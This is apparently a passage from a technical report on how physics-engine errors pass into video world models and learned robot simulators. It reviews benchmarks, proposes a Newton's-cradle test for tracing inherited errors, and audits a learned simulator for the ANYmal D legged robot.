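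Frames of an object that has not yet started to fall look the same under any gravity. The weight the model gives each possible gravity then depends only on the randomization range the developer chose, so that range becomes the model's prior, its assumption before any evidence. An object dropped from one metre lands after 0.58 seconds at 6 m/s² and after 0.38 seconds at 14 m/s². The correct time is 0.45 seconds. With gravity spread evenly over this range, only about a quarter of the generated falls would land within 5% of the correct time. Their average would be 0.46 seconds, so a test that averaged many videos could miss the problem.

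As the earlier calculation showed, gravity g and distance Z affect the object's path through the picture only as the ratio g/Z. If the frames include the beginning of the fall, the model can infer this ratio from a few of them, which is enough to continue the fall but not to predict when the object will reach the floor. If all the clips had normal gravity, the model could work out the distance from the speed of the fall, but randomizing gravity removes that clue.

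Some settings are safe to randomize when training either a policy or a predictor. Colours and lighting are visible in the first frame, so the model does not have to guess them. Friction often is not visible, but it also varies in the real world, so a model may be right to generate clips of objects sliding different distances on an unfamiliar floor. A policy only needs the randomized range to include the real values, but a predictor also needs each value to be about as common in the training clips as it is in the world. Gravity near the ground should therefore have a single value in a predictor's training clips.

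### Evidence from trained predictors

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a video model on random gravity without labels. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test parts of the argument.

PISA offers the closest evidence on randomizing gravity, although its falling-object experiments randomized a different hidden quantity, the object's distance. The model's falls varied in duration, as expected, but their distribution was wrong, and training with rewards made them more alike. Randomizing gravity might therefore produce videos mostly clustered around one wrong value, which would be worse than a spread that matches the training data.

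The damping of the simulated lamps never varied, and Wan learned it from the footage alone. If such a value is correct, keeping it fixed gives better predictions than randomizing it would.

PhysEditWorld avoided the problem by stating the strength of gravity in the prompt. Such labels help only if someone knows the right value when the model is used. That is easy for gravity but may not be for the friction of an unfamiliar floor.

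There is also some evidence that networks can infer hidden settings from motion. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* recovered the strength of gravity from the internal activity of video models. Akkaya and colleagues could eventually predict from their policies' memory whether a cube was larger than average with more than 80% accuracy, but whether it was heavier with only 50% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. They suggest that the policies stored what mattered for the task. A video model has a different task, so it might store different things, but its training would likewise do little to make it infer a property that barely affects the next few frames.

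### Fitting the simulator to real motion

Instead of covering the true settings with a wide range, developers can try to find them. They record a real movement, repeat it in simulation with many different settings, and keep the settings ξ that minimize

Σₜ d(xₜ, x̂ₜ(ξ)).

Here xₜ is the real position at time t, x̂ₜ(ξ) is the simulated one, and d measures how far apart they are.

In *ConCent*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) fit a simulator to a single video demonstration. They represent each object as a cluster of small spheres and adjust the spheres' positions, mass and friction until the simulated object moves like the one in the video. The fit therefore changes the shape of the contact surfaces as well as the usual physical values. They then train a policy with rewards for making the same sequence of contacts as in the demonstration, so that it cannot be rewarded for contacts that exist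 only in the simulator. When the task was to fit a 40-millimetre block into a 42-millimetre hole, this policy transferred to a real robot more reliably than one trained in the ordinary way.

Many developers combine fitting a simulator to measurements with randomization. For *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), researchers at ByteDance measured how the motor current in a robot hand relates to the force at its joints, then randomized effects that are harder to measure, such as slack in the gears. Their policies controlled the hand's grip and turned objects in it without training on the real robot.

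Fitting an engine's parameters has the same limit as randomizing them, because it can only choose among behaviours the engine can produce. Acosta and colleagues got false friction values when they fitted engines to cube tosses. Those values might not reproduce sliding correctly, and footage rendered with them would teach a video model the wrong friction.

### Ten real collisions

*CLASH* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much error remained after fitting, then trained a network to remove some of it. A robot arm struck blocks lying on a surface while cameras recorded their motion. The task was to use the speed, direction and point of impact to predict how a block would move just after it was struck.

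They first trained a small network on 100,000 collisions simulated in MuJoCo with random friction and damping. The network received these values as inputs, so it did not have to average over them. At this stage, they write, it "inevitably inherits the simulator's modeling and numerical errors". They do not report how large the inherited error was, and the network predicts a few numbers instead of video.

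The correction had two steps and used ten real collisions for each combination of material and surface. The researchers first left the network unchanged and searched for the friction and damping values that best matched the real collisions, which addressed wrong settings. To address errors that no setting can remove, they then kept those values and adjusted the network, stopping after ten small updates so that it would not memorize the ten examples.

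The table shows how often each method's prediction was within 10% of the measured result.

| Method | Half-cylinder | Square block | Triangular block |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo with fitted settings | 64% | 50% | 49% |
| Network trained only on ten real collisions | 42% | 42% | 36% |
| Network trained on simulated collisions, then corrected | 76% | 55% | 54% |

The middle row shows how much the simulated collisions contributed. MuJoCo simulates impacts inaccurately, but its simulation is a much better starting point than none, and ten examples were enough to improve on it. For the square and triangular blocks, almost half the predictions were still more than 10% off.

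The researchers then inserted the corrected network into MuJoCo, where it replaced the engine's calculation whenever two blocks collided. When they used this hybrid to plan a single blow to send the half-cylinder to a target, the average miss on the real table fell from 2.5 to 1.6 centimetres. Policies trained in the hybrid were also better at pushing the half-cylinder along a route with repeated blows. They completed the easiest route in 8 of 10 real attempts, compared with 4 for policies trained in ordinary MuJoCo. On the hardest route, they succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, compared with 1.

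The square block still ended up turned about 70 degrees from its target, almost as far as before. He, Guo and colleagues think the cause is friction against rotation. The network corrects only the collision. After the impact, MuJoCo again computes how the block slides and spins, and it slows the spin incorrectly.

### Simulation first, real recordings second

A broader approach is to train a whole predictor in simulation and then keep training it on real recordings. In *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics*, Jing, Bandi and colleagues (2026) did this for a model that predicts how an object will move in a robot hand. The model receives the recent positions of the hand and the object, the commands sent to the hand, and a signal for whether a fingertip is touching the object. They argue that randomizing or fitting a few simulator settings cannot capture contact well, and that such methods "often trade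 accuracy for robustness".

A model trained on thousands of randomized simulated grasps and then on a small number of real ones scored 88.2 out of 100 on a measure of how closely the predicted object follows the real one, for a single object. The same kind of model trained on real data alone scored 81.3. For multiple objects, the scores were 79.1 and 73.3, respectively.

They also counted how often the predicted final position was within 5 centimetres of the real one. Adding simulation raised this from 52.6% to 73.7% for one object and from 47.1% to 64.7% for several. These percentages match counts out of 19 and 17, so the tests may have been very small. The results support pretraining in simulation but do not show whether any particular simulator error survived the second stage.

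In principle, developers could retrain only the part of a model that predicts motion and leave the parts that interpret pictures or judge outcomes unchanged. That would probably take less real data, but it assumes that the simulator's errors are all in the motion.

All these methods require developers to know something about the error before they start.

| Method | What developers need beforehand | What it can leave uncorrected |
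|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | The settings that are uncertain, and a range that includes the truth | Anything that is the same in every draw |
| Fitting settings | The settings that may be wrong, and a recording of real motion that depends on them | Errors in the form of the equations |
| Learned correction | The part of the engine that is wrong, and measurements of what goes into it and comes out | Errors in other parts of the engine |
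| Retraining on real data | The situations in which errors matter, and recordings of them | Errors in situations that nobody recorded |

For video models, the stage at which real data is added also matters. Suppose a developer has 2,000 simulated clips of a collision and ten real ones. If the developer adds the ten to the training set, the simulator's weight in an ideal prediction is 2,000 / 2,010, or 99.5%. If the developer instead uses them to correct the engine before rendering, as the CLASH hybrid would allow for simple blocks, the correction affects all 2,000 simulated clips.

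## Tests that could reveal an inherited error

Developers can correct a simulator only if they know roughly where it is wrong. Someone who has only the finished video model must look for the error in its predictions. They have to show that the model gets some physics wrong, and then that simulated footage caused the mistake. Researchers have built many tests that can show a mistake, but most would give the same result whether the cause was a physics engine, slow-motion clips from the internet or the network itself.

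### Why good-looking video is weak evidence

Many simulator errors look plausible. A ball that leaves a collision at half the correct speed still moves smoothly and keeps its shape, so a viewer who doesn't measure its speed has little reason to suspect an error.

Scores for picture quality can favor a model that shows no motion. *PhysResponse* tested ten video models on 100 simulated scenes and compared each generated video with the simulator's version. It also scored a "video" that repeated the opening frame throughout. This frozen video beat all ten models on PSNR, a standard measure of how closely pixels match, and on two other measures, probably because most of each frame is background, which the frozen video copies exactly and a generated video slightly alters. Of the ten models, PhysRVG had the best PSNR, but it moved its objects only about 1% of the correct distance and had the largest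 gravity error.

*Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in six video generators. All six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a general benchmark of video quality, but only 0.15 to 0.42 out of 1 on tests of mechanics.

Asking a vision-language model to judge the physics is not much better. In the same study, four such models judged whether clips obeyed or broke a physical rule and were right 50% to 66% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) had a smaller model rate the plausibility of 630 generated clips from 1 to 5. The ratings had almost no correlation with how well the motion fitted any physical law. One clip that dissolved into noise got a 5, while a clean, well-tracked fall got a 1. This test used a single model and a single prompt, so other judges may do better. Ratings can still catch gross failures,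 such as an object that vanishes, but they are poor at detecting wrong amounts, which is what inherited errors usually are.

### Changing one cause at a time

A more direct test is to change one cause in a scene, hold the rest fixed and measure how the model's prediction changes. That change in prediction is also how a causal belief is defined. The action-state consistency check on Counter-Strike footage applies the same idea to key presses.

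*PhysResponse* changes gravity, friction or an object's starting speed. The scenes show everyday events, such as a book sliding along a table and knocking a can onto a shelf. The model receives the first frame and a prompt that states the physical values. To find out which values the generated video actually follows, the researchers track its objects and replay the scene in a simulator many times with different settings. The recovered value is the one that gives the closest match,

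θ̂ = arg min over θ of [min over Δ of L(θ, Δ)].

Here θ is the setting (such as gravity), L is the mismatch between the tracked and replayed objects, and Δ allows the motion to start slightly early or late. Everything else in the scene must stay at its known value, because a sliding object slows at a rate of μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravity, so the slide alone does not determine either one.

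When the researchers ran the method on the simulator's own videos, it recovered gravity, friction and speed with errors of 3.6%, 1.4% and 1.1%. The smallest errors for any video model were 73.5%, 68.7% and 53.5%. The requested gravity also had little effect on the models' videos. Within a scene, the rank correlation between requested and recovered gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the ten models, compared with 0.77 for the simulator's videos. When asked for the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 m/s², the model with the lowest gravity error produced motion that fitted 11.8 m/s².

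A model may fail in this way either because it has the wrong physics or because it doesn't connect the number in the prompt with the motion in the picture. Only the first could be an inherited error. Testers should therefore also measure what the model does when the prompt doesn't mention gravity or friction, since that default shows what it learned from its training footage.

*PhysResponse* also tests whether the right event happens. It uses 51 pairs of videos with opposite outcomes, such as a slow book that leaves a can on the table and a fast one that tips it over. A model passes only if it gets both right. The best model passed for 31% or 42% of the outcomes that could be checked, depending on the style of prompt. But those prompts partly described the expected result. Without that description, no model passed for more than 12%.

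Predicting the right event is weak evidence that a model's physics is correct. A can, for example, may fall over at many different speeds. In 929 of the 2,385 cases in which the researchers measured both, the event was right but the recovered gravity was far off. A model with an inherited friction error could therefore pass many tests that check only the event, and an agent relying on it would discover the error only when an exact distance mattered.

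### One random seed can mislead

*PhysResponse* generated each video with the same random seed, the number that determines the noise from which a diffusion model starts. *PhysWeep* shows that changing the seed can change how objects move. Khanbayov and Kurban asked three open video models for simple scenes with different values of gravity, friction, bounciness and other properties. When they asked one model, CogVideoX, for gravity between 5 and 15 m/s², the falling disk accelerated at about 11.4 m/s² with one seed, whatever the request, and at about 7.1 m/s² with another.

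The average of those two values is 9.25 m/s², within 6% of real gravity. A test that reported only the average would make the model look almost correct, although neither video was close. A test with a single seed could find gravity too strong or too weak, depending on which seed the tester chose. Anyone comparing a model before and after training should therefore use many seeds, keep them the same in both rounds and look at the individual values.

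The evidence comes from older models and plain two-dimensional scenes, and many of the videos had no motion that software could measure. Where Khanbayov and Kurban had enough data to check, the seed clearly determined the result in five of eight combinations of model and physical property. In the usable videos from CogVideoX and a second model, DynamiCrafter, balls bounced back with almost no loss of energy, whatever bounciness the prompt requested. The experiment cannot show whether this shared error has a common source.

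### Changing things that should not matter

Some errors come from a false link, like the one between wipers and stopping distance in the imagined driving simulator. To find these, a tester changes something that should not affect the motion. In *CRONOS*, Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) built scenes in Unreal Engine in which an object falls off an edge, hits another object or rolls behind one. They changed the camera position, the surroundings, the type of object or only its colour and surface.

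The test scores each generated video on properties such as a steady background, a stable object shape and plausible motion. Because one opening picture can have several physically correct continuations, the test compares the motion with three simulated versions and uses the closest match. The best model, MiniMax-H3, passed every check in 36% of its videos, and most models did so in fewer than 20%.

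Sensitivity to a change is the average difference in scores between the altered versions of a scene, divided by the average difference between seeds. For example, a value of 1 for colour means that repainting the object affects the scores as much as changing the seed, which sets the starting noise. Colour generally mattered least, although for two of the weaker models it mattered at least as much as the seed. Moving the camera had a large effect on every model, even though it doesn't change the motion in the scene. Models became less sensitive when they received five opening frames instead of one, probably because those frames show how the object is moving.

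The test can therefore reveal that a prediction depends on something it shouldn't. It would miss an error that is the same in every version, because the sensitivity score compares quality across versions, not the motion itself. If balls rebound too weakly in an engine, and a model trained on it repeats that error from every angle and in every colour, the model would look consistent. The separate check on motion might catch the error, but its reference videos also come from a simulator.

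### The same scene, simulated and real

A model that has learned a simulator's physics might do better on simulated scenes than on real ones. *PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares performance on real tabletop recordings with performance on scenes from a two-dimensional physics engine. The benchmark covers levers, inertia and centres of mass, but this comparison uses only the centre-of-mass scenes.

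One test measured how much the object in each generated video overlapped with the object in the reference video, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and how many pixels apart their centres were.

| Model | Overlap, real | Overlap, simulated | Distance, real | Distance, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 0.019 | 0.152 | 108 | 104 |
| Sora 2 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 121 | 99 |
| LTX-Video | 0.005 | 0.028 | 76 | 102 |
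| CogVideoX 1.5 | 0.014 | 0.071 | 223 | 206 |
| Pyramid Flow | 0.012 | 0.061 | 323 | 131 |
| Wan2.2 14B | 0.136 | 0.184 | 181 | 90 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 2B | 0.009 | 0.168 | 217 | 206 |

Six of the seven models had a higher overlap on simulated scenes, and six had a smaller distance. Mak and colleagues conclude that video models overfit to simple synthetic shapes. But all the overlaps are very low. At the highest, 0.184, two shapes of equal size would share less than a third of their area, so the table mostly compares poor predictions.

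Vision-language models answering questions about the same pairs showed a different pattern. GPT-5 was right 70% of the time on real scenes and 35% on simulated ones. Four other models also did worse on simulated scenes, while four did slightly or moderately better. Mak and colleagues suggest that the models that did worse were trained on more photographs than stylized renderings. If so, the gap comes mainly from unfamiliar visual style rather than mechanics.

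*Apple-π* provides a second data point. All 11 models in that benchmark scored higher on cases from Isaac Sim than on real ones, by 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated and real cases do not appear to be matched pairs, so they may differ in difficulty. Only one of the five tasks requires the full motion. The others include copying numbers from a picture and choosing the right equation, where a physics engine's errors can hardly affect the results.

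A better score on simulated scenes is a poor sign of an inherited error, because rendered scenes have clean edges and few distractions, which would help even a model that had never trained on synthetic video. These benchmarks also compare predictions for real scenes only with real references, and predictions for simulated scenes only with simulated ones. A tester could learn more from matched scenes by starting the model from a real picture and comparing its video with both the ending that the camera recorded and the ending that the engine computed for the same scene. Predictions consistently closer to the engine's ending would be real grounds for suspicion.

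### Reading a network's internal activity

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity with a probe, a small formula or network trained to read a quantity, such as an object's speed, from one layer of a larger network. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) applied probes to two encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Encoders turn a video into an internal code and do not generate frames.

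In one test, the probe had to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones, in which an object might disappear or change shape. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the early layers of V-JEPA 2, but rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. In simulated videos of a single ball, probes could read the ball's speed from the first layers on, but could read its direction only from that same depth.

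Joseph and colleagues found little sign that the network uses the direction of motion to decide whether a video is possible. The patterns of activity that carried the two kinds of information overlapped no more than random patterns would. However, both kinds of information depended on short-range connections at that depth. When the researchers suppressed these connections, the direction probe's score (R², where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on impossible videos fell from 78% to 62%. The network's ability to classify still pictures barely changed.

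A probe can read a quantity from a network's activity even if the network doesn't use that quantity to make its predictions. Suppose a network stores an object's speed in two places, and only one of them affects the frames it generates. A probe that read the other copy would report the correct speed even if the generated object moved at the wrong one. The video models that Dai and colleagues tested are a likely example, since their activity indicated upcoming collisions that the generated videos did not show.

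To show that a quantity affects a network's output, researchers have to change the quantity and see whether the output changes. When Joseph and colleagues altered one component of the stored direction, the result was more than 80 degrees from the direction they wanted. Altering dozens of components together brought the error below half a degree. But they also measured this with a probe, so the experiment shows that they could change the probe's reading, but not that the network's prediction would change. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* comes closer to showing an effect on output, because it altered the activity of video generators and found that the generated motion changed.

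A probe can also miss an inherited error, because researchers train it to give the right answers and it can learn to correct a consistent mistake in the network. If the network represented every rebound as half as strong as it really was, the probe would learn to double the number and report the correct value. Probes are better at finding out what a network can distinguish. For example, a probe could identify the activity that separates rendered scenes from filmed ones. If changing that activity also changed how far the model predicts a box will slide, the model would be using the look of a scene to choose between two versions of friction.

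### When a simulator supplies the correct answers

Several of these benchmarks take their answers from a simulator. If the same kind of simulator also produced a model's training footage, the benchmark can mark an inherited error as correct instead of detecting it.

Suppose an engine's friction is too weak, so that a box with a coefficient of 0.30 slides as a real box would at 0.24. At a starting speed of 2 metres per second, a real box with a coefficient of 0.30 stops after v²/(2μg), or 0.68 metres, while the engine's box stops after 0.85 metres. A tester then replays generated videos in this engine, as *PhysResponse* does, to find which friction coefficient they match.

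| Generated slide | Friction recovered by the engine | Error in the benchmark | Error in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 m, learned from the engine | 0.30 | 0% | 25% too far |
| 0.68 m, as in reality | 0.375 | 25% | None |

The benchmark would give a perfect score to the model that inherited the error and a lower score to the correct one. Offsets of this size are realistic. When Acosta and colleagues fitted three physics engines to tosses of a real cube, the best-fitting friction values ranged from about half to twice the measured value.

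*PhysResponse* fine-tunes a version of Wan2.2 on clips from Genesis and Isaac Sim and also tests it on simulated scenes, so lower errors could partly reflect learning an engine's quirks. The error in gravity fell from 95% to 69%, and the error in starting speed fell from 86% to between 46% and 67%, depending on the version. On four kinds of interaction left out of training, the gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%. These gains are too large to come mostly from such quirks, since the original model's objects hardly moved at all. The gravity and ramp-friction errors also fell on real videos, but nobody has made the same check on real collisions, where engines are least reliable. The published errors also omit direction, so a rebound that is 50% too strong counts the same as one that is 50% too weak, although only one of them might match the engine.

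*Principia* avoids simulated answers for its video models by using real scenes and rules about pairs of objects. Two blocks of different mass slide down identical ramps, for instance, and should arrive together. For most of the rules, the score is

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|),

where F₁ and F₂ are two quantities that should be equal, here the two arrival times. As in the earlier test with two falling balls, the scale of the picture and the frame rate cancel out.

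The constants that engines tend to get wrong can also cancel out. If two identical balls fall from different heights onto the same floor, each should rebound to the same fraction of its starting height. Suppose the true fraction is 64%, but a model has learned 16% from a faulty engine. Both of its balls will rebound to 16%, and the model will get a perfect score because the fractions match. Similarly, the momentum test checks only whether a ball released from higher up pushes a block farther, which could be true even if every collision lost most of its momentum. Current models fail even that test, with scores of 0.07 or less, so a subtler error is not yet their main problem with collisions.

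Another test that needs no simulator measures how probable a real video is under a model. In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) added the same noise to forward and backward versions of 1,232 real clips and measured how well 13 video models could remove it. A model that has learned how events unfold should remove the noise less accurately from the backward version, particularly when the clip shows a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer smashing a vase. Several models showed this difference, but they remained well behind people at telling the direction of time. A model's ranking was almost unrelated to how attractive its videos were.

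Playing a clip in reverse is a good test because both versions contain the same frames. But it tests only the order of events, which an engine still gets right when it gets a bounce wrong by 20%. There is no good substitute for finding errors of magnitude by measuring a real object.

### A proposed test that traces an error to its source

The following proposed design replaces the second engine in the matched two-engine experiment with a real measurement, so that the test can find an error and show where it came from.

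The test needs an effect for which the engine and reality differ by a large, known amount. Newton's cradle is a good candidate because, in GAUGE, the last ball took 93% of the momentum in reality and 19% in Isaac Sim. The balls have equal mass, so this share is the last ball's speed divided by the first ball's. Both speeds come from the same video, so playback speed and picture scale do not affect the ratio.

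The test also needs an effect that the engine gets right, to serve as a control. Free fall would do. The steps would be:

1. Film a real cradle and real falls, rebuild both in the engine, and measure both versions.
2. Render two sets of training clips. They show the same falls and the same cradles, but in one set the engine computes the collisions, while in the other a script gives the last ball the correct 93%.
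3. Give the untrained model the opening frames of a cradle, up to the moment before impact, and measure the momentum share in the videos it generates. Use both filmed and rendered frames, and do the same for falls.
4. Train one copy of the model on each set of clips. Then repeat the measurements with the same opening frames and the same seeds.

The same λ as in the two-engine experiment measures the result. If m₀ is the model's momentum share before training, m₁ its share afterwards and e the engine's share, then

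λ = (m₁ − m₀) / (e − m₀).

Suppose the model passes on 76% of the momentum before training and 45% after training on the engine's collisions. Then λ is (45 − 76) / (19 − 76), or 0.54. The model has moved about halfway to the engine's value, and its error relative to reality has grown from 17 to 48 percentage points.

The copy trained on corrected collisions guards against a false positive. Fine-tuning might weaken all collisions for an unrelated reason, such as the model becoming worse at drawing fast motion, but then collisions from both copies would lose momentum. If the corrected copy instead rose to 85%, the copies would differ by 40 points, while their training clips differ by 74. Dividing the first difference by the second again gives a λ of 0.54, this time without relying on the model's starting value. The falls and the filmed frames help separate the remaining explanations.

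| Result after training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| With filmed frames, the cradle moves toward 19% only in the copy trained on the engine's collisions, and falls improve in both copies | The model inherited the engine's error and applies it to real scenes |
| The same happens, but only with rendered frames | The model learned the engine's collisions but keeps them for scenes that look simulated |
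| The cradle loses momentum in both copies | Fine-tuning damaged the model's collisions in general |
| Falls improve, but the cradle stays the same in both copies | The model learned from the clips but did not pick up such a brief event |
| Neither effect changes | The training was too weak to test anything |

The test does not need a huge number of videos. If the momentum share varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 64 videos per condition would give an average with a standard error of 2.5 points, small enough to make a shift of 31 points obvious. The tester should also plot the individual values, because an average of 45% could mean that every video changed, or that half the seeds stayed near 76% and the rest fell close to the engine's value.

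### What could go wrong with it

The model may be unable to draw a working cradle, as happened in most of the GAUGE tests. If a tester discards the failures, the remaining videos from before and after training may not be comparable. It would be safer to compare only videos whose opening frame and seed produce a working cradle in both rounds, and to report the failure rate separately. If too few videos qualify, the slowly fading swing of a lamp would be easier to use, with the correct damping in one set of clips and four times as much in the other.

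Fine-tuning on a small set of cradles is very different from ordinary training, in which simulated clips may make up 2% of the data, so a positive result would show only that the error can pass into the model. To estimate how often it does, researchers would have to mix in real footage in realistic amounts. A more serious limitation is that the result applies to only one effect. A model could inherit errors from simulated collisions but not from simulated cloth, so each type of error needs its own test. λ also doesn't measure how much harm an error does, because an agent may succeed at its task despite the error.

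For a finished commercial model, outsiders usually have no earlier version to compare and no list of its training footage. They could only check whether its errors resemble those of a known engine, and a single match is weak evidence. One of the video models in GAUGE passed on 24% of the momentum in the cradle, the same share as the Newton engine. But a model that had never seen a simulator could produce a similar figure if it showed all five balls moving off together. A match across several unrelated effects, each with an unusual wrong value, would be much harder to explain by chance. Even then, the developer could find out far more easily by training a copy without the simulated clips.

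## What happens to agents trained in a learned simulator

An inherited error causes harm when an agent acts on it. In the earlier friction example, a model predicted that a box would slide 0.85 metres, but a real one stops after 0.68. A robot that relies on that model to move a box 0.85 metres will leave it 17 centimetres short. A policy that practises inside the model will learn the same push, and a test inside the model will show the box reaching its target every time.

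### How a wrong prediction reaches an agent

A planner uses the model to predict the results of several actions and picks the one that has the highest predicted score, which favours actions whose scores the model overestimates. Suppose it compares 100 equally good actions, and the model's score estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the chosen action's estimate will be about 25 points too high.

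Wrong predictions seem to matter most in unfamiliar scenes. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot policy that predicts video as well as choosing actions, and reviews 20 of the policy's failures in familiar scenes and 20 in altered ones. In 19 of the 20 familiar-scene failures, the predicted video correctly showed what happened, including the failure, so the error was in the choice of action. In altered scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from misreading the scene, for example when the predicted video did not match what happened.

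A policy that learns by trial and error inside the model searches much more widely than a planner. Training keeps whatever behaviour earns the most reward, including behaviour that earns it only because the model is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* points out that the policy's choices determine which predictions the model has to make. If the model stays fixed while the policy changes, it fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches.

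Errors can also let a bad policy pass a test. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, ran a robot policy in a video model and in LIBERO, a conventional simulator used as a substitute for the real world. When they added a little random noise to the policy's actions, it succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO but 50% of the time in the video model. Without noise, the policy succeeded less often in the video model than in LIBERO on all four groups of tasks.

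Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the video model still ranks policies correctly, and it did put the three noise levels in the right order. However, the policy without noise had a 67% success rate in LIBERO but, averaged over the four groups, scored only 42% in the video model, less than the noisy version. The margins of error are large enough for chance to explain the reversal, but the gap of almost 60 percentage points between the two policies in LIBERO had still disappeared in the video model.

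*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in seven world models. The team made small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that lowered a policy's success rate in a conventional simulator. In 95.2% of the comparisons in one set of two-armed tasks, the world models understated the drop. A developer who relied on them would overestimate how much variation the policy can handle.

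### A learned simulator for a walking robot

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* traces such errors from the training data to the behaviour of finished policies. Independent researcher Joyjeet Singh completed it in November 2026. The audit examines the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints.

The network receives the robot's last 32 states and joint commands, not video, and predicts the next state as 45 numbers that cover the body's speed and tilt and each joint's angle, speed and torque. Each step lasts a fiftieth of a second. During policy training, each rollout lasts 100 steps, or two seconds.

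The network's developers released a trained copy and 200 seconds of walking data, also recorded in a physics simulator. Singh rebuilt the network, trained about 100 versions of it and trained policies inside some of them. To test the policies, Singh built a separate MuJoCo model of the robot by hand and had them walk in it. The developers' own walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there, so a policy could pass the test.

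### One step ahead and two seconds ahead

Singh compared training the network to predict one step from the true previous state with training it to predict eight steps in a row from its own outputs. In a separate test, Singh removed 30% of a trained network's weights and measured how much of its advantage over a forecast of no change remained.

| Length of prediction | Error of training on true states, relative to training on own outputs | Advantage left after removing 30% of weights |
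|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.02 s) | 0.90 | 90% |
| 24 steps (0.48 s) | 1.5 | 83% |
| 100 steps (2 s) | 2.0 | 39% |
| 368 steps (7.4 s) | 5.0 | −41% |

Training on true states gives slightly better predictions one step ahead, but it doubles the error over the two seconds that policy training uses. A smaller network predicts one step ahead almost as well as the full-size one, but over those two seconds it loses most of the full-size network's advantage.

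The difference between the training methods depends on how the network treats its own mistakes. Singh started two copies of a network from almost identical states and measured how fast their predictions moved apart. In networks trained one step ahead, the gap grew at a rate of 0.61 per second. In those trained on eight of their own steps, it shrank at 0.43 per second. If these rates hold for two seconds, a small error is multiplied by

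e^(0.61 × 2) = 3.4 or e^(−0.43 × 2) = 0.42.

A score for the next frame alone could mislead developers of video world models in the same way.

### Disagreement as a warning

A later version of the Robotic World Model makes five predictions at each step. Policy training subtracts the disagreement between them from the reward, which is meant to keep the policy away from states the network has not learned to predict.

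Disagreement was a good indicator of which predictions were worse. After 100 steps, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ordering. But it greatly understated the size of the errors. The true value fell within one predicted standard deviation only 4.6% of the time, compared with about 68% for an accurate estimate of uncertainty.

To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100 steps. A developer could correct for a constant factor by increasing the penalty's weight, but no single weight is right at both the start and the end of a rollout.

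The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, which limits how much they can disagree. The released program also feeds their average prediction back to all of them at every step, so their differences cannot build up. When Singh let each one continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. These figures come from recordings that the released network may have seen during training.

### Policies that leave the training data

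In a first trial, Singh trained policies inside three of the rebuilt simulators. The three policies earned rewards of 3.8 to 5.1 inside the learned simulators but fell in every MuJoCo episode. A policy trained in the released simulator earned a reward of only 2.1 but fell in just 10% of MuJoCo episodes.

Much of this is because none of the recording's 10,000 rows shows a fall, so the rebuilt networks had no example of one. When the failed policies ran inside these networks, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a predicted fall. The policies could therefore try unstable movements without losing reward. They reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as the developers' policy did.

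The result would have been the same even if every recorded step had been physically correct, because the gap came from the choice of what to record.

More data did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million steps in MuJoCo, many with noisy or random movements, and trained new simulators on them. In one of them, the policy learned to end each episode almost immediately because the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking. The average episode shrank from 228 steps to 1. Singh attributes part of this failure to two design mistakes, one of which was training on only about a tenth of the data.

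### Better predictions and worse walking

Singh next made small changes to the released simulator, in which policies could learn to walk, by fine-tuning it on data from MuJoCo, the physics used to test the policies. Singh trained two or three policies in each of 18 fine-tuned copies and scored their walking. The developers' policy scores 0.94, and standing still scores 0.07. A copy counted as a failure if at least two of its policies scored below 0.15.

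| Fine-tuning steps | Copies that failed, original learning rate | Copies that failed, a tenth of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 4 | Not tested |
| 20 | 4 of 4 | Not tested |
| 80 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 160 | Not tested | 2 of 2 |
| 320 | Not tested | 2 of 2 |

All 18 copies predicted MuJoCo motion one and eight steps ahead better than the released simulator did, yet policies trained in 13 of them failed. At each of these lengths, the three copies with the lowest error all produced failing policies. Only two copies had a lower error than the released simulator 100 steps ahead. Error at 100 steps did not reliably predict walking either, with a rank correlation of 0.16 (95% interval −0.34 to 0.65).

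Running the developers' policy inside each simulator was the check that ranked the simulators best. Singh measured how well the policy followed its speed commands there and how much the five predictions disagreed. These measurements had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84 with the walking scores of the policies trained in each simulator. Eight-step error had a rank correlation of about −0.4, so it ranked the simulators partly in reverse.

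This was a secondary result, and the audit's main comparisons between checks were inconclusive. All 19 simulators in the ranking were the released one or copies of it, so the test may measure little more than how much each copy differed from the original. The test also requires a policy that can already walk, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

### What the audit says about physics engines

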